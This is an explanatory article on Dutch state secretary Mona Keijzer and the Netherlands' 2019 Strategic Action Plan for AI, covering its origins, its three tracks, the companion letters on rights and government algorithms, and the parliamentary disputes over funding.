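# Mona Keijzer and the Netherlands' 2019 Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence

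## Who is Mona Keijzer, and how did she come to present a national AI plan?

The Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence was the Netherlands' first national AI strategy. Mona Keijzer, then state secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, sent it to the House of Representatives (the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament) on 8 October 2019 on behalf of the cabinet. The plan, also known by its Dutch abbreviation SAPAI, set out how the government wanted to promote AI in the economy and public services while protecting citizens' rights.

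The plan, titled *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie* in Dutch, used a definition of AI from the European Commission, the EU's executive. It defines AI as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some degree of autonomy, to reach specific goals. HSD Foundation's *Launch Dutch Strategic Action Plan for AI and AI Coalition* (2019), a notice from a security network in The Hague, described AI more loosely as machines and software that imitate the human thought process. The Commission's definition doesn't require a system's workings to resemble thinking. It is less clear whether it covers simple scoring formulas, which also worried Dutch politicians.

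### Career

Keijzer was born in Edam in 1968 and studied public administration and public law at the University of Amsterdam. She worked as an environmental lawyer for local and provincial government, and later as a lawyer and mediator. From 1998 she sat on the municipal executive of Waterland, north of Amsterdam, and then on that of neighbouring Purmerend. She entered the House of Representatives in 2012 for the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA), a centre-right party. She covered health care, asylum, integration and culture there, but not technology.

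In October 2017 she became state secretary in the third cabinet of prime minister Mark Rutte. Rutte dismissed her on 25 September 2021 for publicly criticising the cabinet's coronavirus measures. Two years later she joined the Farmer–Citizen Movement (BBB), and she served as its minister of housing and spatial planning from July 2024 to February 2026. She then left the BBB group in the House and sat as an independent. On 7 December 2026 she founded her own party, Vooruit CVN (Vooruit Conservatief Vrij Nederland, "Forward Conservative Free Netherlands"), according to NPO Radio 1's *Gaat Vooruit CVN de rechtse kiezer voor zich winnen?* (2026).

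The action plan dates from the middle of this career, two years into her time at the economics ministry.

### The office and the subject

A Dutch state secretary is a junior minister who answers to parliament for their own portfolio but is not a full member of the cabinet. Keijzer's portfolio covered consumer policy, small and medium-sized businesses, telecoms, post and market regulation. A strategy for the entire government went well beyond those areas, and she could not have settled one alone.

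The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2018), the verbatim record of a committee debate on 20 September 2018, gives the clearest account of how Keijzer became responsible for the subject. She told the committee that the 2017 coalition agreement contained a great deal about digital matters, more or less for the first time. It gave the digital economy to her ministry, digital government to the interior ministry and cybersecurity to the justice ministry. The same questions came up in all three areas, and no strategy covered them all. Keijzer, her interior colleague Raymond Knops and the justice minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, took the lead in writing one. By her account, the rest of the cabinet backed them at once.

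Under this division, AI fell to the economics ministry. The cabinet treated digital technology as one of the "key technologies" in its innovation policy, the Dutch category for technologies with very wide uses. The employers' organisations that wanted an AI plan dealt with the economics ministry. The ministry also had first responsibility for the Dutch response to the European Commission's April 2019 paper on human-centred AI, although the paper was largely about ethics.

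The arrangement puzzled some members of parliament. Mahir Alkaya of the Socialist Party pointed out that privacy, benefit fraud and the conduct of companies all involve algorithms, yet each belonged to a different member of the government. He asked whether Keijzer was the state secretary for digitalisation. She replied that she was, but the interior ministry would answer a recent opinion from the Council of State, the government's main legal adviser, on what digitalisation does to the relation between citizen and state. At the end of the debate, Alkaya said he had held back points on other ministers' fields because he did not believe that raising them with her would lead to anything.

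His complaint also applies to the action plan to some extent. Keijzer could coordinate, and she could speak for her colleagues once they had agreed on a text, but she could not decide how the police or the benefits agency would use an algorithm.

### From a digital strategy to an AI plan

The three ministries' overarching document was the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy of June 2018. It aimed to lead and seize opportunities, let everyone take part, and build trust in the digital future. Keijzer called it work in progress and insisted that it was no "little plan with a little budget". The committee liked the idea of a single strategy better than the contents. William Moorlag of the Labour Party compared it to a blast of shot, and Alkaya thought it was mainly a decent summary of what was already going on. The strategy offered little on AI beyond a list of ongoing studies, including work by Utrecht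 University and by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government on long-term questions.

Kees Verhoeven, of the liberal party D66, asked for the chapter he thought was missing. He expected AI to be the most far-reaching technology of the coming years and found its treatment in the strategy rather thin. The new chapter, in his view, should cover four things:

- an algorithm watchdog, meaning some form of supervision over algorithms;
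- a separate budget for innovation in AI;
- support for talent, including people trained in ethics and the social sciences as well as engineers;
- a view of how competition policy should deal with AI.

D66 was part of the coalition, so this pressure came from an ally. Mustafa Amhaouch, from Keijzer's own party, the CDA, wanted a firm ethical framework for digital matters in general, including AI, before anyone wrote a separate chapter on AI.

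Keijzer agreed that there had to be a Dutch AI strategy, rather than just a chapter, and promised to work for one. She also told the committee that the employers' federation VNO-NCW and Team ICT, a public-private group for the digital sector, were already working on an AI action plan in consultation with her ministry. She said yes when Alkaya asked whether ethics would be part of the work and whether bodies such as the Rathenau Instituut, which studies the effects of technology on society, would have a place in it.

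Verhoeven was pleased, but he said words like "research", "science" and "business" still made him slightly nervous, because members might talk in committee and then hear a year later what had come of it. The plan reached the House one year and eighteen days after that debate, close to the delay he had described.

The employers' report, *AI voor Nederland* ("AI for the Netherlands"), appeared in November 2018, eleven months before the cabinet had its own text. The European Commission had also called on EU countries to draw up action plans based on cooperation and a human-centred, socially responsible approach, according to the action agenda of the Netherlands AI Coalition (VNO-NCW, 2019). The coalition, a partnership of companies, public bodies and research institutions, grew out of this work. A public-private AI Taskforce had meanwhile argued for a common approach and for investment, and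 had identified five conditions for the wider use of AI, including a strong research base and enough trained people.

In the September debate Verhoeven had also asked for AI to be a theme at the government's first annual digital summit, and Keijzer had promised to recommend it to her partners. AI became the central theme of the summit, the four-day Nederland Digitaal conference in Hilversum in March 2019. There she announced that the cabinet would present a strategic action plan for AI before the summer. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that she intended the plan to cover policy choices on education, research and innovation, along with the use of data, the transparency of algorithms and ethics. The cabinet would draw it up with a national AI coalition started by VNO-NCW and the small-business federation MKB-Nederland. On 21 March, at the conference, the trade association Nederland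 ICT handed Keijzer a code of conduct for the ethical use of AI.

Organised business therefore had a strong position in the plan's early history. It drafted first and set up the coalition with which the cabinet meant to write the plan. It is harder to establish how much of the final text came from the employers. Keijzer saw nothing odd in the method. She had told the committee in 2018 that ministry officials do not think up AI policy by themselves but develop it with universities, advisers and companies, and she considered the Netherlands very successful at working that way.

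The summer of 2019 came without a plan. Other countries already had national AI strategies by then, and the Netherlands still had none.

Meanwhile, the health ministry contributed to the text. According to De Argumentenfabriek's *Doelenkaart Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie (SAPAI)* (2019), the economics ministry also brought in the firm, which turns policy questions into structured charts, and its staff held several "thinking sessions" with civil servants to clarify and order the plan's goals. Keijzer gave no reason for the missed date when she sent the plan to parliament. The delay was probably due to the number of ministries that had to agree, but this is a guess.

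### The launch on 8 October 2019

Keijzer alone signed her covering letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019), but she wrote in its first sentence that she was also acting for seven colleagues: the ministers of justice, legal protection, social affairs, education, primary and secondary education, and the interior, and the state secretary for the interior.

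Two other letters went to the House at the same time. The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, sent one about AI, public values and human rights, writing on behalf of Keijzer among others, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019). The other concerned safeguards against the risks of data analysis by the government, on which Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, had drawn up guidelines. Keijzer explained that the action plan set out the cabinet's overall approach and touched only briefly on public values, because AI's effects on them were complex and potentially significant enough to be treated separately. The plan alone therefore gives an incomplete picture of the cabinet's views on risk in October 2019.

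The plan was launched publicly the same day at the Humanity Hub in The Hague, alongside the Netherlands AI Coalition, which then had some 65 participants. In a statement printed by Computable, Keijzer said that AI was already changing the world profoundly, and that people had to make the technology work for them and not let it run their lives. She said a coordinated approach by the cabinet would lay the basis for AI to contribute to society, jobs and incomes, and would keep the Netherlands an innovative front runner. She added that companies, research institutions and public authorities would soon have to increase the amount they were already investing together.

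In the letter to parliament, she wrote that the Netherlands had to speed up the development and use of AI if it and Europe wanted a place at the front of a globally competitive economy. She argued that companies, from start-ups to large corporations, would decide whether the country led or followed others. She also expected AI to help with an ageing population, climate change, food safety and health care. But she wrote that the country should not ignore the challenges of protecting privacy, non-discrimination and personal autonomy.

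The argument rests mostly on competition, but Keijzer offered little evidence in the letter that the Netherlands was losing. She did not compare figures for Dutch investment, research or take-up with those of other countries. She called the country's starting position excellent, citing its digital connections, its tradition of cooperation between government and business, and its world-class research. She warned that the country could fail to use those advantages while others moved ahead. That is a reasonable ground for having a strategy, but it does not establish how fast a government should go or how much it should spend.

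## What did the action plan say?

The cabinet's main objective was for the Netherlands to increase prosperity and well-being by profiting from AI's social and economic opportunities while safeguarding the public interests involved. The official English text, the Dutch government's *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out three tracks based on this objective, with eleven further objectives in total.

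| Track | Objectives |
|---|---|
| 1. Capitalising on societal and economic opportunities | AI helps to solve societal challenges; government makes the best use of AI in its public tasks; AI entrepreneurship grows |
| 2. Creating the right conditions | Research and innovation are of high quality and lead in Europe; training is excellent and more people can work with AI; more usable data is available; digital connectivity is among the best in Europe |
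| 3. Strengthening the foundations | Public values and human rights remain protected; everyone can trust the way organisations use AI; markets are open and competitive and protect consumers; citizens, businesses and government remain safe |

Most of these describe conditions the cabinet wanted to achieve or maintain. The cabinet did not say what level of research quality, talent or trust would count as success, and it called the plan a first step.

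### Track 1: using the opportunities

The action plan, like Keijzer's letter, gave companies the main role. The government had to create the right conditions, encourage innovation and use AI in its own work. It wanted to work with companies and research institutions, especially through the Netherlands AI Coalition, in fields such as security, health care, farming and the energy transition.

The police were already using AI to select relevant images for investigations, pick out promising cold cases and handle reports. They had also set up the National Police Lab AI, a long-term partnership with scientists, who studied how AI could make policing more effective, how to make the AI explainable and what ethical questions it raised. The cabinet was more cautious about the courts, where it wanted small, manageable experiments that did not involve pending cases for the time being.

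In 2019 the interior ministry also ran two trials with the Association of Netherlands Municipalities (VNG) and others, on building ethics into a system's design and on making algorithms transparent. The interior and justice ministries had accepted 21 proposals for feasibility studies on AI in the public sector, and a round for prototypes was to follow in 2020. Several ministries and municipalities were also working on ways to spot potential poverty early, which the cabinet hoped would prevent suffering and high costs. Such prediction can easily involve profiling individuals, which the cabinet treated as risky elsewhere in the package.

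The Netherlands had more than 300 AI start-ups and scale-ups, which provided over 9,000 full-time jobs. These companies struggled to recruit AI staff because they often could not pay high fixed salaries. Most of the measures for them were general business policy, such as better access to risk capital. The foreign ministry was to appoint six officers by 2020 to help start-ups abroad, in places such as San Francisco, Singapore and Berlin. From 2020 the Chamber of Commerce would give smaller firms practical information about AI.

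### Track 2: creating the conditions

The plan gives more evidence than Keijzer's covering letter does that the Netherlands was lagging. The Dutch share of the world's AI publications had fallen from 4% to less than 2%, mainly because other countries had greatly increased their efforts. In response, the Dutch Research Council (NWO) was to publish a broad AI research agenda, and the AI Coalition was to oversee a proposal for a knowledge centre that would lead in Europe. The education ministry was buying a new national supercomputer for researchers.

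Every university with a bachelor's programme in AI had capped enrolment for 2019–2020, because student numbers were growing faster than the universities could find lecturers and the money to pay them. The cabinet called this undesirable and asked the universities to address it in their sector plans and to cooperate with each other and with employers. It conceded that the country would still have too few AI experts even if the universities solved all their capacity problems. It also planned to add digital literacy to the primary and secondary school curriculum, with a legal basis in 2021.

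The cabinet also wanted companies and public bodies to share more data. It preferred that companies share voluntarily, with compulsion only where necessary, and it wanted people and companies to keep control of their data. It gave the example of the Personal Health Train, in which a hospital or other data holder keeps its records where they are and researchers send their algorithm there to learn from them. The economics ministry was to take stock of such solutions and look for ways to encourage them.

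The action plan had only three actions on connectivity. The economics ministry would give AI some attention in an existing plan for digital networks, and it would talk to the parties involved about using AI to run networks. The third action concerned computing power. The cabinet acknowledged that the Netherlands and Europe might not have enough computing power for their ambitions, but its only action on companies' access to it was to cooperate with other EU countries in a programme due to start in 2021.

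### Track 3: strengthening the foundations

The cabinet argued for this track partly on practical grounds, because it thought AI could not succeed without the trust of citizens and businesses. An October 2018 survey had shown that people saw many opportunities but worried about privacy, wrong decisions based on inaccurate data, and errors that nobody could correct any more.

On fundamental rights, the cabinet's starting point was that lawmakers, government and courts must make human rights effective, and that the digital age does not fundamentally change this. It listed the main dangers:

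- Biased data, biased algorithms or classification errors can lead to discrimination.
- Facial recognition and techniques that derive personal data from other data can violate privacy.
- Personalised search results and the automatic removal of content can restrict freedom of speech.
- AI can dehumanise people's treatment and influence their choices.
- People cannot easily contest a decision in court if they do not know whether an algorithm contributed to it, or on what assumptions.

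The cabinet accepted that its own use of AI might restrict fundamental rights. It said such restrictions could be necessary and justified, but always required a clear and verifiable legal basis that served a legitimate and proportionate purpose, guarded against arbitrary use and offered adequate legal protection. These are ordinary tests for restricting a right, and the cabinet added none specifically for AI.

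Most of the actions on rights were research. The Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) would study AI's impact on public values. Utrecht University was examining decision-making algorithms in five cases, including self-driving cars, judges and content moderation. Tilburg University was looking at facial recognition and privacy. The interior ministry was setting up a "transparency lab" to help public bodies explain and account for their algorithms. The labour inspectorate planned to run an algorithm developed by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights over all job advertisements from 2018 to detect age discrimination.

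For ethics, the cabinet relied on the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which contain seven requirements. People should keep control of AI systems, and the systems should be reliable and secure. Organisations should protect privacy when handling data, be open about their use of AI, treat different groups fairly and take account of the environment. Someone should also be accountable for the results. The cabinet initially left it to the market to decide how to apply the guidelines. The Commission had started a pilot in June 2019 to test the guidelines in practice, and the cabinet and the AI Coalition tried to get as many Dutch companies and public organisations as possible to take part.

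The cabinet was more demanding about AI with serious consequences. In many cases, it wrote, people should be able to check a system if it had legal effects, had a major impact on people or society, or left little room for human intervention. It described several ways of doing this:

- An organisation can tell people that AI helped to make a decision.
- It can explain its procedures: who developed the system, who can intervene, who answers for errors and how to challenge a result.
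- It can open up the training data, the model and the source code. The cabinet called this technical transparency and warned that it could expose trade secrets or personal data, or let outsiders manipulate the system.
- It can explain the system or a single result in plain language. One method is to show which input would have had to be different for another outcome. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, could learn what income would have been enough.

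The cabinet admitted that some "black box" techniques are inherently very hard to explain. It did not impose on companies a general duty to explain their AI. Consumer law and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already required some openness, and the cabinet also welcomed voluntary audits and quality marks. If companies failed to take enough responsibility, it could consider further legislation, possibly for specific sectors. The precedent was finance, where European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to assess their systems every year and ensure that a human can switch off one that malfunctions.

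Under the plan, regulators would continue to oversee their own fields. The health inspectorate, for example, would deal with AI that counts as a medical device. The cabinet would study whether regulators were well enough equipped to oversee algorithms and whether there were gaps in oversight, but it did not propose the single algorithm regulator that D66 had asked for. On liability for damage, the cabinet waited for two European expert groups.

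The chapter on markets deals largely with the power of big online platforms. A newcomer with a better but "untrained" algorithm can lose to an established firm because that firm has more data. Companies can also use AI to carry out price-fixing agreements, and the cabinet thought fully autonomous algorithmic cartels might develop. The cabinet wanted a European regulator that could impose obligations on dominant "gatekeeper" platforms before any finding of abuse. The Dutch competition and consumer authority, ACM, had a team of lawyers, economists and data scientists to build up expertise.

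Consumers face a related imbalance because companies increasingly know which nudges work on them. The cabinet held that sellers remain responsible under consumer law when they use AI. It had also approved a European directive that requires companies to tell consumers when they set personalised prices automatically. The cabinet raised questions about intellectual property, such as who owns an invention made with AI, but did not answer them.

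The plan discussed national security at some length but listed only two actions, both of them studies. One was on AI's impact on national security and the other on new technology in cyber defence. The cabinet warned of attackers taking over vehicles or vital infrastructure, malware that alters itself to avoid detection, and fake audio and video that people can barely tell from the real thing. It wanted developers to build security into AI from the design stage, and the Netherlands to depend as little as possible on ICT from countries with offensive cyber programmes against Dutch interests. It insisted that all weapons must comply with international law and pointed to an international consensus that autonomous weapons should remain under "meaningful human control".

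| Type of measure | Examples in Track 3 |
|---|---|
| Existing law | GDPR, equal treatment laws, consumer and competition law, financial trading rules, international law on weapons |
| New law | Directive on personalised prices; copyright exception for text and data mining by research organisations; proposed EU powers over gatekeeper platforms; wider EU merger notification |
| Voluntary guidance | EU ethics guidelines, technical standards, the AI Impact Assessment (a tool for checking a planned use), audits and quality marks |
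| Further study | AI and public values, facial recognition, algorithms used in different business sectors, supervisors' capacity, trade agreements, national security |

About half of Track 3's 27 actions were studies or explorations. Four concerned new law, though none concerned a law on AI as such, and all four originated in Europe or called for European action.

### The interior minister's letter on human rights

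In a 2020 reply to parliament, the Dutch government said that the action plan and the two letters from the same day together set out its AI policy.

Interior minister Kajsa Ollongren coordinated policy on AI and fundamental rights, while each minister remained responsible for their own field. Her letter, *Beleidsbrief AI, publieke waarden en mensenrechten* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2019), sets out the opportunities, risks and existing policy for each right it covers. Her account of discrimination goes further than the plan's. She explained that a classification system will always put some people in the wrong category because it applies patterns found in groups to individuals. Better data can reduce these errors but, by her account, cannot remove them all.

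Ollongren considered some other risks smaller. Personalised news had not yet had a large negative effect in the Netherlands, and the government was not using AI to influence people's behaviour. Companies were increasingly doing so, and the cabinet intended to study how this affected personal autonomy.

The letter also contains the package's clearest statement on advanced AI. Ollongren distinguished narrow AI, which performs one task such as recognising images, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could carry out general tasks. She wrote that AGI was still in its infancy and that such self-thinking and self-reasoning systems existed only in theory so far. Experts disagreed widely on whether and when anyone would build one, for which her annex cited a 2016 survey of experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. She therefore confined the letter to narrow AI. This disagreement could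 also have been a reason to prepare for AGI, but the action plan has no measures for it either.

Ollongren judged that the cabinet was aware of the risks but that its policies sometimes overlapped or were fragmented. Within a year, her ministry would set up a platform for public bodies to share knowledge and coordinate policy. It would also turn the idea of "human-centred AI" into concrete design principles, starting with non-discrimination. She thought it was too early to judge whether audits and standards worked, let alone to make them compulsory. To inform the public, her ministry had already published a special issue of the *Donald Duck* comic about AI and fundamental rights.

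### The letter on government data analysis

Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection at the justice ministry, wrote the other letter, also on behalf of Raymond Knops, the state secretary for the interior (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2019). It covers only data analysis by public bodies. Dekker reasoned that any legal safeguards for companies belonged at European level because many companies operate across borders.

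In the plan's summary, the cabinet had written that the necessary legislation was already in force or being prepared. Dekker was more critical, saying that existing rules, including the GDPR, were not tailored closely enough to algorithmic data analysis to limit its risks sufficiently. For example, the GDPR's duty to explain the logic behind profiling protects only the people whose data an organisation processes, and only if the profiling is part of automated decision-making. The duty might therefore not apply to an agency that used a profile only to help an official choose whom to inspect.

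Dekker wanted to start with guidelines, which the government could adapt as the technology changed, and introduce legislation later to strengthen supervision and enforcement. The legislation would cover the profiling of individuals and some analyses of areas, such as predictions of crime in a street or neighbourhood, if they used personal data and carried similar risks. Public bodies would have to inform the public about these analyses and should not use algorithms too complex to reasonably explain.

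He also proposed letting developers process sensitive personal data when necessary to prevent discrimination. This addressed a difficulty in the guidelines annexed to his letter, the Dutch government's *Richtlijnen voor het toepassen van algoritmes door overheden*. The guidelines told public bodies to check algorithms for discrimination, but according to a footnote, the law did not yet allow checks using data such as race.

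The guidelines were not binding, but public bodies should preferably follow them or explain why they had not ("comply or explain"). A consultative body on digital government had preferred to call them a *handreiking* (roughly "guidance"), but the cabinet thought that word sounded too optional. Under the guidelines, public bodies had to, among other things, know the risks, document their data and models, validate the results and answer for decisions even when someone else had built the algorithm. They also had to consider whether they needed AI at all, since more traditional methods were often good enough. The guidelines described deep learning as less suitable for decisions because it relies increasingly on correlations rather than causes.

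The guidelines sorted algorithms into five categories, which determined how much a public body had to disclose. The first covered simple algorithms whose every choice follows from legislation and policy rules. For very complex ones, publishing the code would explain little, so the public body had to describe the purpose, assumptions and data. The last category covered algorithms for which openness was undesirable because it might help people evade them, for instance in criminal investigations. That is a large exception, and someone whom an algorithm wrongly singles out for investigation has an especially strong reason to want an explanation.

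The cabinet planned to test the guidelines in the transparency lab and evaluate them shortly after the summer of 2020. It also promised a study of their impact on municipalities. The justice ministry commissioned the study, and VNG Realisatie, part of the association of Dutch municipalities, delivered it in October 2020 as *Impactanalyse Richtlijnen voor het toepassen van algoritmen door gemeenten (tweede fase)*.

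According to Dekker's letter, he had general responsibility for transparency, verifiability and legal protection in relation to AI, while Knops dealt with public administration and Keijzer with business and consumer protection. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020) shows that Dekker and Knops answered a House committee's written questions about the letter in May 2020.

### Governance and the list of actions

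The cabinet intended to update the plan every year. It would use the progress report on the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy to inform the House about the plan's actions, rather than write a separate one for AI. A national council for that strategy would discuss progress, and each ministry would evaluate its own actions in its own way.

Appendix 1 of the plan lists 105 actions: 36 in Track 1, 42 in Track 2 and 27 in Track 3. About 30 have a date for a start, a publication or a deadline. Nine include a sum of money, and only one of those, a €2.3 million research call on explainable and responsible AI, is for AI alone. Only one action has a figure that the cabinet labelled a target. It was for 200 small and medium-sized businesses to be working with innovative ICT applications, "including AI", by 2020, so a business could count towards it without using AI.

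A few other actions can be counted, such as the six officers for start-ups abroad. Many are much vaguer and use verbs like "explore", "stimulate" and "strengthen". Some were already complete, including a letter on privacy that Dekker had sent to the House in June 2019.

Some of the dates had also passed by the time Keijzer sent the plan on 8 October. The plan announces a subsidy scheme for vocational colleges "in the summer of 2019" and has data science trainees starting that September. This suggests that officials wrote much of the text before the summer, when the cabinet had originally meant to publish it. Members of parliament could use the list to check whether a study had appeared or a scheme had opened, but it gave them little help in judging whether Dutch AI research had improved or whether people trusted AI more.

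## Was there enough money behind the plan, and what did it pay for?

The action plan had no budget of its own. Ministries were already paying for AI research and projects, and the cabinet added up that spending in an appendix. The cabinet also wanted to spend more but had not yet found most of the money.

On launch day the economics ministry put public spending on AI at €64 million for 2019 and said it hoped to double it, as Computable reported. The Netherlands AI Coalition had a larger target of €2 billion over seven years, half from public money and half from companies. The public half comes to about €143 million a year, which is fairly close to the €128 million a year the government would spend if it doubled its 2019 spending at once and kept it there for seven years.

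In the appendix, the Dutch government estimated its basic funding for AI research and innovation at about €45 million a year:

- €15 million helped Dutch companies take part in European technology programmes.
- €11 million from the economics ministry went to the research organisation TNO, regional development agencies and a top-up for research that companies and public institutions pay for together.
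- €10 million paid for AI-related security research by TNO for the defence ministry.
- €5 million came from other ministries, including justice, the interior and agriculture.
- €4 million came from the education ministry and the research council NWO, for public-private research.

The €19 million gap between €45 million and €64 million equals a grant that researchers at six Dutch universities had recently received to study how AI can strengthen human intelligence. The ministry probably added this single grant to the €45 million to get its 2019 figure of €64 million. If so, reaching €128 million a year would have meant almost tripling the regular funding.

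Even the €45 million was an estimate. Most Dutch innovation money goes through schemes open to any technology, so officials can only work out afterwards how much went to AI. One scheme for small and medium-sized businesses, for example, supported about 30 AI projects between 2013 and 2017, with €1.9 million from the economics ministry.

### The Netherlands AI Coalition

*Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen*, the founding paper of the Nederlandse AI Coalitie, lists five initiators: the business initiative NL Onderneemt!, the economics ministry, TNO, the university association VSNU and Dutch Digital Delta, the "top team" for the digital sector. Keijzer's ministry had helped to found the body that now wanted €1 billion from the state. The founders meant the coalition to speed up the use of AI throughout the country.

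The coalition worked on matters that every sector shares, such as research, training, start-ups and public acceptance of AI, and set up working groups for particular fields, starting with health care. By June 2020 it also had groups for energy, mobility and logistics, security, government and the technical industry, and was discussing one for shipping with the port of Rotterdam, the research institute Deltares and Delft University of Technology. Regulators took part in some activities but did not join, because they wanted to stay independent.

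It grew quickly, from 65 participants at the launch to more than 300 organisations in June 2020, according to that year's update of the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy (Dutch government, 2020). Its products at that point were modest, including a one-day course in which people built their own machine-learning models, and a publication and a training course on sharing data responsibly for AI.

Keijzer told parliament that Philips, Ahold, the railway company NS, the bank ING and the airline KLM had also joined a "kickstart" initiative within the coalition and would invest their own money in more AI professors. When people asked her, as they sometimes did, whether this threatened the universities' independence, she replied that a university rector had told her companies trusted the universities with the work precisely because of that independence.

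### The debate of 12 March 2020

The House debated the action plan with Keijzer on 12 March 2020, five months after she had sent it. That day, the government asked people to start working from home because of the coronavirus. Five standing committees and a temporary committee on the digital future held the debate together, and eight members attended. The agenda also included quantum technology and public investment in key technologies generally, so members and Keijzer kept moving between AI and key technologies as a whole.

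The sharpest criticism of the plan's funding came from parties in Keijzer's own coalition. Verhoeven of D66, who had asked for a separate AI budget in 2018, thought the plan invested too little. He said too much of the government's €1 billion came from general schemes whose spending the government attributed to AI afterwards. The total also relied on uncertain sources such as the National Growth Fund, a planned public investment fund that was far from operational. He asked how the cabinet would guarantee that the Netherlands invested enough.

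Dennis Wiersma of the VVD, the party that led the cabinet, counted €45 million a year in basic state funding and compared it with the coalition's target, which he put at €145 million. The exact target is nearer €143 million, which leaves a gap of about €98 million. With the ministry's figure of €64 million, the gap would be €79 million.

Wiersma wanted to close part of the gap from existing budgets. He proposed spending an increase of roughly €20 million in the National Science Agenda, a publicly funded research programme, on key technologies. He also wanted to reserve some of NWO's €100 million for public-private research and to raise the government's top-up on such research from 30% to 50% for key technologies.

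Amhaouch, from Keijzer's party, the CDA, doubted that the regular budget could ever pay for a big step forward in AI. He looked to the growth fund instead and said money should not be the problem if there were good plans. Wiersma, also from a governing party, objected that this could take a year or two and wanted to start the next day.

Members outside the governing parties pressed Keijzer on investment too. Kathalijne Buitenweg of GroenLinks, the green party, asked what the ministry was proposing, for example for the planned fund, to greatly increase state investment in key technologies. Wybren van Haga, an independent member, suggested reserving a substantial part of that fund for these technologies.

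### Keijzer's answer

Keijzer replied with a much larger number. The Tweede Kamer's verbatim record shows how she built it up:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Key technologies in the Knowledge and Innovation Covenant, an agreement between government, companies and research institutions | €981 million |
| Estimated 15% share of the WBSO, a tax scheme for research and development | €165 million a year |
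| Total | just over €1.1 billion a year |

The first amount rested partly on assumptions about money that the partners had not yet divided. When Wiersma asked how much was public, Keijzer said that €567 million was private and the remaining €424 million public, but subtracting the private money from the total gives €414 million. Adding the tax scheme brings the public share to about €579 million, or half the total.

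She then compared her €424 million with the covenant's full €4.9 billion and accepted a suggestion that it was about 10%. Moments later she withdrew the comparison because the €4.9 billion also included private money. With private money included in both figures, key technologies received about 20% of the total.

None of this settled Verhoeven's point, because the €1.1 billion covered quantum technology, photonics and other fields as well as AI, and Keijzer gave no separate amount for AI. She said only that her remarks on key technologies applied to AI too. Her method also illustrated his complaint, since she had estimated the share that came from the WBSO, a general scheme.

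She defended such schemes, saying that they had served the Netherlands well and that other European countries asked her how the Dutch did it. Companies paid half the covenant's costs, which she took as a sign that the work was good for the country's future income. She also argued that moving all the money to key technologies would take it away from other social goals that the governing parties had agreed on.

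Buitenweg argued the opposite, quoting Keijzer's top civil servant, Maarten Camps. Camps had written that general schemes are cheap to run and carry little risk of backing the wrong companies. But he also wrote that these schemes can leave socially useful innovation short of money, because companies choose what is most profitable for them, and that the schemes tend to encourage small improvements rather than breakthroughs. Keijzer agreed with Camps that the government should keep the general schemes and also make more targeted investments, but that did not settle the amount.

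Keijzer thought Wiersma's proposal for the National Science Agenda was sensible, but she could not decide on it without the education minister. She had no money for a higher top-up and refused to make promises about the growth fund. She said she would argue for key technologies within the cabinet, but when Van Haga took this as a commitment, she denied having made one.

When asked about large French and German contributions to quantum research, Keijzer said that President Macron stood in front of Versailles and flung two or three billion into the world, whereas the Dutch made policy together with universities, businesses and regional authorities. She described a different way of spending money but did not show that the Netherlands could manage with less.

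### What the advisory council had recommended

Both sides cited the AWTI, the government's advisory council for science, technology and innovation, which had briefed members before the debate. Van Haga pointed to its finding that Dutch research was excellent or better in almost all key technologies, and to its warning that investment was too fragmented. Amhaouch cited the council to argue that the Netherlands invested too little compared with other countries.

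Keijzer stressed the council's favourable view of Dutch research and of the country's ability to turn knowledge into products. She added that it did not want extra money for key technologies to come at the expense of general schemes. That supports her defence of those schemes, but also implies that the extra money had to come from elsewhere.

The council also wanted stronger national programmes for key technologies and a task force to coordinate the ministries, as members recalled in a follow-up debate on 4 June. Keijzer thought there was already plenty of coordination.

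### The money that followed

In that June debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie en sleuteltechnologieën* (2020), Wiersma, Amhaouch and Eppo Bruins submitted a motion to spend what remained of that year's increase in National Science Agenda funding on key technologies such as AI. Keijzer asked Wiersma to hold the motion until the cabinet had responded to a related advisory report. When he refused, she advised the House to vote against it because the budget belonged to the education minister.

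Three weeks later Keijzer found some money herself. The updated digitalisation strategy, which the cabinet sent to the House on 25 June according to the Tweede Kamer, included €23.5 million for the coalition's actions in 2020–2024. This grant was separate from the €23.5 million she had named for quantum technology in March. Both came from money the cabinet had set aside for key technologies in 2019, before choosing which ones to fund.

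Computable (2020) described the AI grant as additional to existing investment. That is correct in that it came on top of the estimated €45 million a year, but Keijzer was allocating money her ministry already had. The AI and quantum technology grants together average €9.4 million a year, so they probably used nearly all of the €10 million a year for key technologies that the cabinet had mentioned in the action plan.

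The AI grant averages €4.7 million a year, about a twentieth of the gap Wiersma had identified. The coalition was to draw up a starting programme and coordinate the work.

Other ministries and funds contributed as well:

| Money | Amount | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition's actions, 2020–2024 | €23.5 million | Keijzer |
| Quantum technology, 2020–2024 | €23.5 million | Keijzer |
| New national supercomputer | €18 million | Education ministry |
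| AI research in the National Science Agenda, 2020 | €15 million | Education ministry (€7.5 million) and other ministries |

The National Science Agenda figures come from van Gerven's *23.5 million additional funding for Dutch AI Coalition*, which also describes the €64 million of 2019 as start-up capital for the coalition. But the ministry had presented that sum as the government's total AI spending that year, so the coalition did not receive €64 million at its launch.

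In April 2020, a national funding round for large research facilities also provided €35 million for projects involving AI, data sharing and computing power, in fields from radio astronomy to biodiversity. Counting all of that in 2020, along with the basic funding, the coalition's grant and the National Science Agenda money, gives a generous total of about €100 million, which is still well below €143 million.

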